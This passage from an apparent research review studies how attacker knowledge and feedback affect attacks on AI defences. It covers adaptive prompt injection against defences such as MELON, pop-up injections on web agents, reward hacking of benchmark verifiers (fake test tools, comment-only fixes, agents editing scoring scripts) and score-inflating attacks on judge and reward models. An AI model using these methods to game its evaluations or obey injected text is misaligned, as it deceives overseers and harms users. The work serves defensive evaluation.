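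More attempts alone can also raise attack success. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent models undisguised harmful requests and counted a goal as achieved if any attempt worked. The attacker learned nothing between attempts. Against Vicuna, an older open model, the attack achieved 58% of the goals within 5 attempts, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. Newer models were much more resistant, and the success rate against GPT-4o rose only from 7% to 11% over the same range.

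A long run of attempts can break a defence that looks sound in a short test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes black-box campaigns of 500 rounds in which the attacker adapted to earlier replies. Among defences that relied on the model's own judgement, the strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. Output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but none of these attackers had inside access to the filter.

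The attacker's skill has become more important since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and that the simpler adaptive attacks of 2025 have mostly stopped working. The Google DeepMind team had groups of AI agents search for injections, sharing notes and their best attempts. These groups still broke every model tested, and more capable attacking models had more success against every target.

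Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's job easier in two ways. They switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and their injected instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model could not resist them just by detecting harmful requests. They chose such actions to measure whether a model can distinguish its user's instructions from a third party's.

### Defences that rely on a secret

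Among Nasr and colleagues' results, those for MELON come closest to isolating the effect of attacker knowledge. MELON detects prompt injections by running an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned in the first run. If the agent attempts the same action both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags the tool outputs as containing an injection. The attacker is not supposed to know about the substitute request.

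Without explicit knowledge of MELON, the search attack reached an attack success rate of 76% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, using injections found by chance that worked only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the model that writes the attacks full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The model soon produced conditional injections, which the agent would ignore when summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

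Knowledge of the safeguard therefore raised attack success by 19 percentage points, cutting the attacker's failure rate from 24% to 5%. With 80 test scenarios, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large, though variation between searches may account for some of it.

The attacker that succeeded 76% of the time had not received the paper, but it could query the defended agent hundreds of times and learn from the replies. AgentDojo's static attack, which does not learn from replies, succeeded against the same agent and defence 23% of the time. Search and feedback therefore added 53 points, and knowledge added another 19. The split might have been different if the attacker had received the paper before the feedback.

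MELON is a special case because attacks on it succeed or fail depending on whether they account for how it works. For the prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defence and without it. An attacker who didn't know about Spotlighting would write much the same injections as one who had read its paper. Against MELON, an injection that fools the agent is caught unless it is also written to distinguish between the two runs, which anyone who has read the MELON paper knows how to do.

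The undisclosed defence had some effect against participants who were unaware of it. In the competition's MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. The effect varied by model, and one version of GPT-5 did slightly worse with MELON than without. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

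Under Kerckhoffs's principle, MELON's substitute request would have to serve as a key that the defender can change. Rewording the request would not stop the conditional attack, which depends only on the second run being a summary. Drawing the second task at random from a large and varied set might make the attack harder.

Data Sentinel uses a secret string somewhat like a key, but an attacker can succeed without learning it. The defence prompts a detector model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the string, Data Sentinel classifies the text as safe, on the assumption that an injection would have distracted the model. The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that still let the detector repeat the string but changed the main model's task, for example from judging a message's sentiment to detecting spam. The main model then did the attacker's task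 with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

This attacker had a description of Data Sentinel from the start but still did badly at first. Its score jumped only after it had found a few inputs that partly worked, so knowledge of the method was not enough without feedback. The score also included how likely the detector was to produce the secret string, which an outsider would not normally see.

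### Fixed, adaptive and transferred attacks on web agents

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison, using agents that browse the web for a user. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, they placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary sign-in notices, security checks or permission requests, but their buttons led to an attacker's page or download. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the false login form, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence raised an alarm.

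The non-adaptive attacker did not know the defence and used one default page for each case. The adaptive attacker knew the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and could revise the page over up to ten rounds of feedback. The attackers in this comparison therefore also differed in both knowledge and feedback.

Zhang and colleagues tested browser-use agents, which see a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot. Adapting the attacks raised the average attack success rate across all the defences from 81% to 92% for browser-use agents and from 78% to 92% for computer-use agents.

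These averages rose so little because most of the defences hadn't been stopping the default pages anyway. With no defence at all, the default pages succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time. The large increases came where a defence had worked:

- SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, went from 15.9% to 80.6% on browser-use agents and from 24.3% to 78.3% on computer-use agents.
- In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning, went from 36.9% to 69.8% on computer-use agents.
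- DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, went from 60.9% to 88.3% on computer-use agents.

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity. The adaptive attacker received the measured values after each attempt and could change the page's background.

Part of any increase comes from making the pop-up more persuasive. Three of the detectors raised no alarms on the default pages, so an attacker had nothing to evade. Adaptation still increased attack success rates against these detectors by four to seven percentage points. That is a rough estimate of what ten rounds of revision add when the defence has no effect, and it is small compared with SnapGuard's increase of more than 50 points. The comparison can't show how much of SnapGuard's increase an attacker could have achieved with the feedback alone.

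For some defences, the choice of static attack set mattered even more than adaptation. WARD, a detector trained to recognise malicious pages, reduced the success of an older set of pop-ups, which stated the malicious instruction openly, from 35.1% to 0% on browser-use agents. The new default pages hid their purpose and succeeded against the two versions of WARD 88.7% and 87.0% of the time, although Zhang and colleagues had not tailored them to WARD.

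In the transfer test, the attacker could not query the target agent. Zhang and colleagues took pages that reliably fooled one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and showed them unchanged to agents built on two other models behind the same defence. On browser-use agents, the pages succeeded 84.1% of the time against Gemma and 94.7% against Muse Glimmer, compared with 96.6% against Qwen. On computer-use agents, the rates were 92.2% against Gemma and 83.9% against Muse Glimmer, compared with 98.3% against Qwen. An attacker who has a copy of the defence to practise on therefore doesn't need access to the target agent. These figures cover only pages that had already worked on Qwen, so they overstate how well an average page transfers.

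Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages, which reduced the default pages' success rate to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups shown to browser-use agents and on 38.9% of those shown to computer-use agents, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers don't report a new adaptive attack on the retrained version.

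### Two smaller comparisons

Informed attackers do not always do better than uninformed ones. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), white-box attackers, who knew how a defence against injections worked, and a black-box attacker, who saw only the system's answers, had success rates within sampling error of each other. But each attacker faced only 30 scenarios, with up to ten attempts at each. At success rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 25 points between two groups of that size, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as MELON's. The researchers also gave the black-box attacker a strong language model to judge whether each attempt had worked, and a real attacker would have to build its own judge.

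Some safeguards keep attack success low even after the attacker has searched for ways past them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) started with attacks that succeeded 74% of the time on an undefended model, then continued the search against each of seven safeguards. Five made no clear difference, but a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content, reduced the success rate to 3%. As with any measured rate, a stronger attack might raise it.

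### Do real attackers have this much access?

Some developers object that such tests assume an unrealistic attacker. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for customer-facing agents at Uber. The attacker in its threat model can send unlimited queries and read the replies, but can't see the agent's instructions, memory or internal reasoning. Luo and Han also study only black-box attacks, and they cap the number of queries because each one costs money and risks detection.

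Nasr and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Their results also suggest that the effort is often small. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. PIGuard raised the median for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, which would slow an attacker down but hardly stop one.

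Published jailbreaks rarely need inside access either. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 attack methods, only six of which require the target's weights. The rest query the target, some with the help of a substitute model.

The objection is stronger for feedback. Few services would show an attacker a filter's confidence score or the agent's reasoning, and the search and the human participants benefited from such feedback. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop many attackers in practice. Nasr and colleagues broke all four filters but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

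*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that works on the prompt alone, openly limits its experiments to attackers who don't know about the defence. It distinguishes them from attackers who know that a defence exists and attackers who know its exact rule, and it makes no claim of robustness against the last group.

Knowledge of a safeguard can also greatly reduce the work an attack requires. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defence for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false text. The attack reused text from earlier work but left out one string that the defence relied on. The attacker only had to read the defence's specification, without any optimisation or queries to a model.

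## What does an attacker gain by reading a verifier's source code?

An attacker who reads a verifier's source code can see every check that a submission has to pass, which parts of a task the verifier never checks, and which files and programs the checks rely on. Two audits published in 2026 suggest that this knowledge helps attackers a great deal. Blind attackers cheated the verifiers of 15% of the tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, while an auditor that had read the source code built an exploit that passed nearly every Terminal Bench task. The audits also differed in their models, instructions and feedback, so source access may explain only part of the gap.

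### How a program verifier grades an agent

A task for an AI agent consists of a written instruction, a verifier and usually a reference solution that the agent doesn't see. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. When the agent finishes, a controlling program called the harness starts the verifier, often a script that runs a series of tests. The harness turns the test results into a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

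*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Terminal Bench checks an agent's work. The harness copies the tests into the sandbox where the agent has been working, runs them there, and searches their printed output for lines that report a pass or a fail.

This process can go wrong in several places. The tests may check something easier than what the instruction asks for. The agent has administrator rights in most of the sandboxes, so it may have replaced a program that the tests use, and the harness may then read text from that program instead of from the tests. The harness can also misread output that the agent hasn't tampered with. Terminal Bench's harness passed a submission if every reported test had passed, so it would also pass one for which no test had reported anything.

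### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the flaws that caused them into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to search for these flaws in a benchmark, a collection of tasks with verifiers.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share files or programs | SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, runs its tests alongside the agent's changes, so a file the agent adds can alter every test result |
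| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers | The public code of NetArena, a set of network-management tasks, includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs the agent's text as a program | The grader for AgentBench's database tasks executes some answers as Python code |
| Judge prompt injection | A judge model may take the agent's answer for an instruction | WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
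| Weak string matching | The verifier accepts any answer that contains the right text | In WebArena, a reply that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes many counting questions |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier skips the check that matters | FieldWorkArena, a set of workplace tasks, checks that the agent sent the last message but not what the message contains |
| Trusting untrusted output | The harness accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks, takes the score from a file that the agent can write |
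| Excessive permissions | The sandbox has rights that the task doesn't need | AgentBench's database sandbox runs with administrator rights and can control other sandboxes on the same machine |

Some of these flaws do little harm alone but make others worse. AgentBench's excessive permissions don't change any scores, but an attacker who can run code in the grader could use them to take over the host machine.

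The value of the source code also varies between classes. An attacker who has read only the instruction might guess that a verifier just looks for the right number somewhere in the answer, but is much less likely to guess that AgentBench's grader executes answers of a particular form as code.

### The blind audit

In an audit published in June 2026, Zhong and colleagues measured how often attackers succeed without being shown the verifier's source code. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks: Terminal Bench, Terminal Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA. They gave each agent the task's instruction and told it to find a shortcut past the verifier.

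A judge model then read the record of the agent's actions in each passing attempt and removed the honest solutions, which left 3,632 hacks. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no honest solution that the judge had mistaken for cheating. They don't report a similar check for hacks mistaken for honest work. Such errors could make the number of hackable tasks too low.

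The agents hacked 323 of the 1,968 tasks, or 16%. Of these, 238 came from SETA and 85 from the Terminal Bench family. The agents hacked 13 of 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. Zhong and colleagues released the 323 tasks and the records of the hacks as a dataset called Terminal Wrench.

Many of these hacks needed only a good guess about what a programmer would find easy to check. One task asked for a script that diagnoses disks from raw measurements. The agent noticed that the test files' names included words such as "healthy" and "failing", and wrote a script that used the names instead of the measurements. Another task asked the agent to change a configuration file so that a service would wait for its disk before starting. The agent added the required line as a comment, which has no effect. The verifier only searched the file for that text, so it passed the change.

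Some tasks had several independent weaknesses. One SETA task, for example, asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process that looked like the display, and others replaced the program that lists resolutions with one that printed the three expected values.

### An audit with the source code

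BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from the benchmark's whole code repository, including the verifier. It first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a submission, and notes each point where material from the agent enters the verifier. It then looks for the eight classes of flaw, with help from programs that search code for known dangerous patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible.

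The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run BenchJack on ten benchmarks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exploits passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all 731 in SWE-bench Pro and all 369 in OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks. The lowest score of the nine was 79 of 88, on SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks. On AgentBench, the exploit passed only 300 of 903 tasks because the flaw it used affected only the database tasks.

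The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how easy the benchmarks are to cheat. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score. The exploits also confirm only the flaws they use, and the evidence for the rest is mainly the auditing agent's own reading of the code.

BenchJack may read everything while it looks for an exploit, but the exploit itself must run the benchmark in the official way, with the benchmark's default agent or a minimal one, and without changing the benchmark's code beforehand. It may use only information a model could observe and actions it could take during a normal run. Otherwise, an auditor could edit the verifier in advance or give the agent the answers, which would not show what an agent could do by itself.

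Under this rule, an attacker may need the source code to discover an exploit but not to carry it out. BenchJack's near-perfect scores therefore show that a blind attacker could succeed if it already knew the exploit, perhaps from a description in its training data. They don't measure how often a blind attacker would succeed.

In later experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave attackers source code but told them to ignore any exploit that an attacker would have almost no chance of discovering without it, such as overwriting a particular internal variable by name. This instruction limits how hard an exploit may be to discover without the source, whereas BenchJack's rule limits what an exploit may use when it runs. An exploit that uses an obscure flaw through ordinary actions would satisfy BenchJack's rule but not the instruction.

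Some of BenchJack's exploits don't clearly follow its own rule. To run an exploit, BenchJack replaces the AI model with a script that sends prepared replies. On WebArena, the script also replaced the judge model and reported that the answers were correct. A model taking the test would not normally control its judge, so the reported score overstates what a model could achieve on tasks graded by a judge model. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the exploit downloaded the original public data to reconstruct the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat.

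Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown AI models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that models might find some of them hard to construct.

### Comparing the audits on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench appears in both audits, but the attackers differed in more than their access to the source code.

| | Blind audit | BenchJack |
|---|---|---|
| Access during the search | The task and its working environment | The whole repository, including the verifier |
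| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Claude Code |
| Instructions | Find a shortcut past the verifier | Follow a three-stage audit based on eight classes of flaw |
| Feedback | None from the verifier | Can run the exploit and revise it |
| Form of attack | Separate attempts on each task | One exploit for all tasks |
| How the researchers ruled out honest solutions | A judge model read each passing attempt | The exploit never attempted the task |
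| Result | 13 of 89 tasks | 241 of 241 tasks |

The two results may not cover the same tasks. Wang and colleagues list Terminal Bench as having 89 tasks but report their exploit's result on 241.

Using one exploit for every task gave BenchJack a large advantage. The verifier downloads a testing tool before it runs the tests, and the exploit interferes with that tool so that a fake one reports a pass. The same weakness occurs throughout the benchmark, so finding it once is enough. In the blind audit, each agent had to start over on every task, with no information in the instruction about what the verifier would download.

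In further experiments by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked 77 tasks from the two main versions of Terminal Bench without seeing any verifier's source code. The blind audit had found 28 of these tasks (36%) hackable. With up to nine attempts at each task and no hints, Gemini hacked 66% of the 77 tasks. It hacked all of them when the researchers allowed up to 24 attempts at each task and gave it, in each attempt, a description of one of eight exploits that other people had published. A judge model had again removed the honest solutions.

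More attempts and published hints can therefore close a gap as large as the one between the audits. But the 77 tasks aren't a fair sample of Terminal Bench, because the researchers kept only those a weaker model could solve honestly.

One of the eight descriptions covered the trick BenchJack used. With that hint and one attempt per task, Gemini passed the verifier 32% of the time, compared with 241 out of 241 for BenchJack. Knowing the trick was evidently not enough to exploit it reliably. BenchJack could read exactly how the verifier downloaded its tool, test the exploit and correct its mistakes, so the difference reflects feedback as well as source access. The best of the eight hints worked 87% of the time, which suggests that an attacker without the code can sometimes do nearly as well as an auditor who has it, if given the right hint.

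BenchJack's developers also had some prior knowledge. One version of its instructions gives a very similar attack on Terminal Bench as an example, although the published results come from another version.

Neither audit isolated the effect of source access. Doing so would require testing the same model with and without the source code, while keeping the tasks, instructions, feedback and number of attempts the same.

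### An exploit that blind attackers missed

The KernelBench exploit that slowed the reference program is a more direct example of what reading the source can add. It came from task 046, which asks for a fast program that averages blocks of values in a three-dimensional array. The verifier checks that the output is correct, then divides the reference program's running time by the submitted program's.

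Suppose the submitted program and the reference program each take 10 milliseconds, which gives a speed-up of 1. An honest agent that halves its program's time gets a speed-up of 2. A cheating agent can leave its program unchanged and make the reference take 100 milliseconds, which gives a speed-up of 10. The submitted program's output is still correct, so it also passes the correctness check. In the real exploit, the attacker made the reference program do pointless calculations before each timed run. The reported speed-up was 93,862, so if the submitted program took 1 millisecond, the reference took about 94 seconds.

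Attackers didn't need the source code to learn the formula, because Zhong and colleagues state it in their standard prompt for attackers on KernelBench. But the prompt also instructs attackers to minimise their own measured running time, which directs attention to the denominator. Attackers who read the source code can also see how the verifier measures the numerator and that the two programs run in the same process. The shared process is why the submission could find the reference program and alter it.

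Zhong and colleagues don't report how many attempts the verifier-aware attackers made to get their two successes, so readers can't compare their success rate with the blind attackers' zero out of 49. The blind attackers' rate is also uncertain, because even attackers who found the exploit in 6% of attempts on average would fail 49 times in a row about one time in twenty.

The experiment allowed three attempts in each of eight rounds with source access, so the missing number of verifier-aware attempts is at most 24 per task in one run. If both successes came from one such run on task 046, verifier-aware attackers succeeded at least 8% of the time. But if there were 24 verifier-aware attempts and source access made no difference, both successes would still fall in that group by chance about 10% of the time.

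Besides the source code, the verifier-aware attackers could read summaries of their failed attempts from the same round, including the verifier's output. The researchers also patched the verifier after each successful exploit, which closed off familiar routes and may have pushed the attackers towards unusual ones. The verifier-aware attackers found something that 49 blind attempts missed, but the example doesn't measure how much the source code contributed.

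### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Developers can look for a verifier's mistakes before using it on any agent. One way is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers that supply the reward in reinforcement learning. If such a verifier accepts wrong answers, training will teach the model to give them.

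Ray wrote deliberately flawed verifiers for mathematical answers, tool calls (structured text that tells a program which function to run) and short Python programs, and paired each with a stricter version. A generator produced particular kinds of wrong answers, such as a response that mentions the correct number but gives a different final answer. The flawed verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Ray had designed them to catch these kinds of mistake.

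Each wrong answer that only the flawed version of the verifier accepts points to a flaw to fix. Ray added the missing checks one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the acceptance rate for wrong mathematical answers from 83% to 23%, and stricter comparison of numbers then cut it to zero. For tool calls, checking the values inside the call made the largest improvement, cutting the rate from 75% to 37%.

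Ray also tested existing open-source software. The math-verify checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while a checker based on the SymPy mathematics library accepted none. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers. All ten wrong answers that math-verify accepted contained the correct value but didn't present it as a final answer in the form Ray required, so a developer with a looser standard might not call them errors. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A false-acceptance rate of zero can therefore mean that the test never reached the checks it was meant to evaluate.

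Attackers in Ray's experiments drew answers from a fixed pool of templates and saw only the reward for each one, not the verifier's source code. Within two queries they found an exploit in 94 of 100 trials on the flawed mathematics verifier and in 98 of 100 on the tool-call verifier. Within four queries they succeeded in every trial. Source code could save such an attacker only a query or two, whereas on task 046 an attacker without the code might need dozens of attempts or never find the exploit. But the pool contained many templates that suited the flaws, so an attacker who had to invent the answers would probably need longer.

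Ray then simulated training with a simple search that kept and varied the highest-reward templates. Against the flawed mathematics verifier, the search reached an average reward of 0.97 out of 1, but the stricter version accepted only 15% of the answers. Against the stricter verifier, the average was 0.76, and all the rewarded answers met the stricter standard.

### Reading the scoring code and changing it

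Some agents can edit the scoring code as well as read it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that train machine-learning models in a workspace that also contains the script for measuring the models' accuracy. An agent can raise its score by altering the script or by reading the test data during training.

The researchers compared four arrangements. The first left everything open. The second protected the scoring by calculating the result with a clean copy of the code outside the workspace. The third blocked access to the test data during training, and the fourth combined both protections. They tested each arrangement with scripted attacks in 120 runs for each of two language models.

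| Arrangement | Altering the scoring code | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks are static, so they show only that each protection stops the attack it was built to stop. Their success rates were the same with both language models, probably because the scripts did the same thing with either one.

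Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that they asked to improve the score, with no suggestion of cheating. These agents altered the scoring code in half the runs and never read the test data during training. Locking the scoring code reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero. It also increased median running time by 25% to 31%, compared with about 2% for control runs in which the agent changed nothing.

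The 50% figure may not apply to current agents. The two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and already old by 2026. The researchers counted any edit to the scoring script as attempted tampering, so the figure may include clumsy edits as well as deliberate cheating. It also combines equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, and most of the edits may have come from one of them.

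The locked arrangement stopped an agent from changing the code that produced the official score, but the agent could still read the copy in its workspace. The experiment therefore measures the effect of editing the code, not of reading it. An agent that can only read a scoring script could still search it for missing checks, as BenchJack did, but none of the scripted attacks tried this.

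## What changes when the verifier is itself a trained model?

An attacker can read a scoring script to see which checks are missing. A trained verifier's rule is encoded in millions or billions of weights, and an attacker can't tell from reading them which bad submissions will pass, so the attacker has to search for those submissions. White-box access speeds up the search, much as it does against an image classifier, but attackers who see only scores can search too.

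### Judges and reward models

Developers commonly use two kinds of trained verifier. A judge model is a language model prompted with the task, grading instructions and the submission. It outputs a verdict, a score or a choice between two answers. A reward model is a network trained to output a number. Process reward models, which grade mathematical reasoning, score every step of a solution, and a separate rule combines the step scores into one. Developers use the combined score to pick the best of several solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

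An attacker without the weights might still know which model is the judge, what its prompt contains or how the verifier combines step scores. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 works, describes a comparison in which changing the judge's prompt template shifted its robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

Unlike a script that only compares numbers, a judge can also mistake part of a submission for instructions, as WebArena's could.

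### Gradient search on a known reward model

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three open process reward models with full access to their weights. They took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and used gradients to find a single string of tokens that raised the reward when added to any of these solutions.

The smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, was easy to attack. A string of 100 tokens raised its average reward from 0.237 to 0.954 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same string raised the reward for flawed solutions to the following year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924, so an attacker could prepare it once and reuse it. It was mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". The larger Skywork-7B's reward rose only from 0.287 to 0.352.

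On a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the attack lowered the reward from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this model resists the attack, probably because it scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. But an attacker who adds nothing keeps the original 0.658, so the drop shows only that the search failed, and a string that raises the reward may still exist.

An attack with less access found a weakness in the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to solve AIME problems, with only a reward model's scores as feedback. Its rewards rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute about 43% of the increase to style. Against Skywork, it learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Against Qwen, it learned to write very little, which left few errors to find. As with image classifiers, the success of an attack with less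 access suggests that the white-box attack was faulty. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters had little chance of solving competition problems anyway.

Some weaknesses appear without any search. Pairing solutions with unrelated questions typically lowered Skywork-7B's reward by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's.

### Padding a solution with easy steps

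The rule that combines step scores is ordinary code, and knowing it can tell an attacker which exploit to try. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an attacker appends m steps with an average score of u. The overall average then changes by

m / (k + m) × (u − r).

Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the last one contains the error. A verifier that averages the step scores gives the solution 0.7. An attacker can raise that to 0.825 by adding four empty "checking" steps that score 0.95 each. If the verifier uses the lowest score instead, the extra steps leave the result at 0.1.

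Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested this on the same Qwen model. They started from correct solutions to school-level problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and counted an exploit whenever the score still went up. Their search used only scores and kept the strongest attack for each of 25 combinations of edit type and size. It found 44 exploits when the verifier averaged the step scores, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294, but only one when the verifier took the lowest step score. Taking the lowest score doesn't stop an attacker from rewriting the weakest step, and it gives no protection if the model scores every wrong step highly.

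Shihab and Afrin then trained the model on the exploits they had found and attacked it again from scratch. The share of attacks that worked fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The largest gain fell proportionally less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. A developer who counted repaired flaws would therefore have overestimated the improvement in the worst case. Shihab and Afrin also simulated a verifier with 576 regions of known severity. After they repaired 96% of the regions, the worst remaining flaw was 62% as severe as the worst original one.

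*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes this kind of repair continuous. One model learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that still look right, while the reward model learns to catch them. The training covers only the errors the first model learns to write, so other exploits, such as padding, may still work.

### Phrases that work on more than one judge

An attacker without access to a judge can search for an exploit on a substitute. In an early example, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) used a small open model, FlanT5, to find phrases as short as four words that raised the score of any text they followed, according to Al Masoud and colleagues. The phrases also worked on larger judges, including GPT-3.5, which consistently gave the attacked texts top marks. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool than judges that scored one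 text at a time. A filter for improbable wording caught many of the phrases, but an attacker could search for phrases that also pass the filter.

Later work covered by the survey found weaknesses in newer judges:

- Maloyan and Namiot (2025) hid instructions in the material being graded. Attacks made for one open model worked on another 50% to 63% of the time. Average success rates were 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.
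- Shi and colleagues (2024) used gradients to write the hidden instruction and succeeded 89% to 99% of the time.
- Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that judges serving as reward models sometimes accepted an "answer" that was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening for a line of reasoning. False acceptance rates reached 80%.

Some attackers target the grading instructions instead of the submission. Ding and colleagues (2026) made small edits to a judge's written criteria. The edits barely changed the judge's results on standard tests but reduced its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%. Independent reviewers rated the altered criteria higher than the originals, so proofreading would probably not have caught the change.

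### Twenty-five tries at a closed judge

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can see only a judge's scores. Their attack, BITE, starts with a good answer and tries to raise its score by changing its presentation with eight kinds of edit, such as making the answer longer, adding headings or emoji, or making the tone more cheerful. In each round, the program picks one of the three best versions so far, chooses the edit that looks most promising, and has a language model apply it. The program then uses the judge's score to update its estimate of how well that edit works. The attack stops after 25 rounds.

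The table gives the average gain in score for each judge, with the best of eight earlier attacks for comparison.

| Judge | BITE | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 |

The averages appear to combine two kinds of grading. In a separate test with Qwen as the judge, the gain was 2.69 when Qwen scored single answers from 1 to 9, but 1.42 when it compared two answers on a narrower scale. The comparison with earlier attacks also favours BITE, because five of those attacks had only one attempt each.

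BITE's learning contributed little, since a version that chose edits at random ended only about 0.1 points lower on average. Most of the gain therefore came from the list of edits and from keeping the best of many attempts. Some edits also go beyond style. One adds an invented book citation, and another can claim that earlier graders gave the answer full marks. Yang and colleagues report that most edited answers kept over 90% of their meaning, but a language model made that assessment too.

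Answers tuned to one judge transferred poorly to the others. Those tuned to Qwen transferred best, although Qwen was hard to fool with answers tuned to other judges. All five judges favoured longer answers and italics, but they differed on other features, such as special characters, which Gemini and Qwen rewarded and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised. Knowing which judge to practise on therefore helps an attacker a lot with this method, but it matters less for the phrases and hidden instructions above.

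A common correction for style estimates how much of a score comes from simple features such as length and headings, then subtracts that amount. The attacked answers kept nearly all their gains after this correction.

### Judge hacking in robustness tests

Researchers who test language models for jailbreaks usually rely on a judge model to decide whether a reply is harmful. If the attack also uses a judge's scores, it may find harmless replies that the judge misclassifies as harmful. This is called judge hacking, and it inflates the attack success rate (ASR) because those replies are counted as successes.

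Repeated sampling can have the same effect by accident. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and a tester counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply to a request. If the errors are independent, a model that never produces harmful text will appear to fail on about 9.5% of requests with 100 replies per request, and on almost all of them with 10,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares five attacks that involve the judge to different degrees.

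| Attack | Method | Use of a judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged | None |
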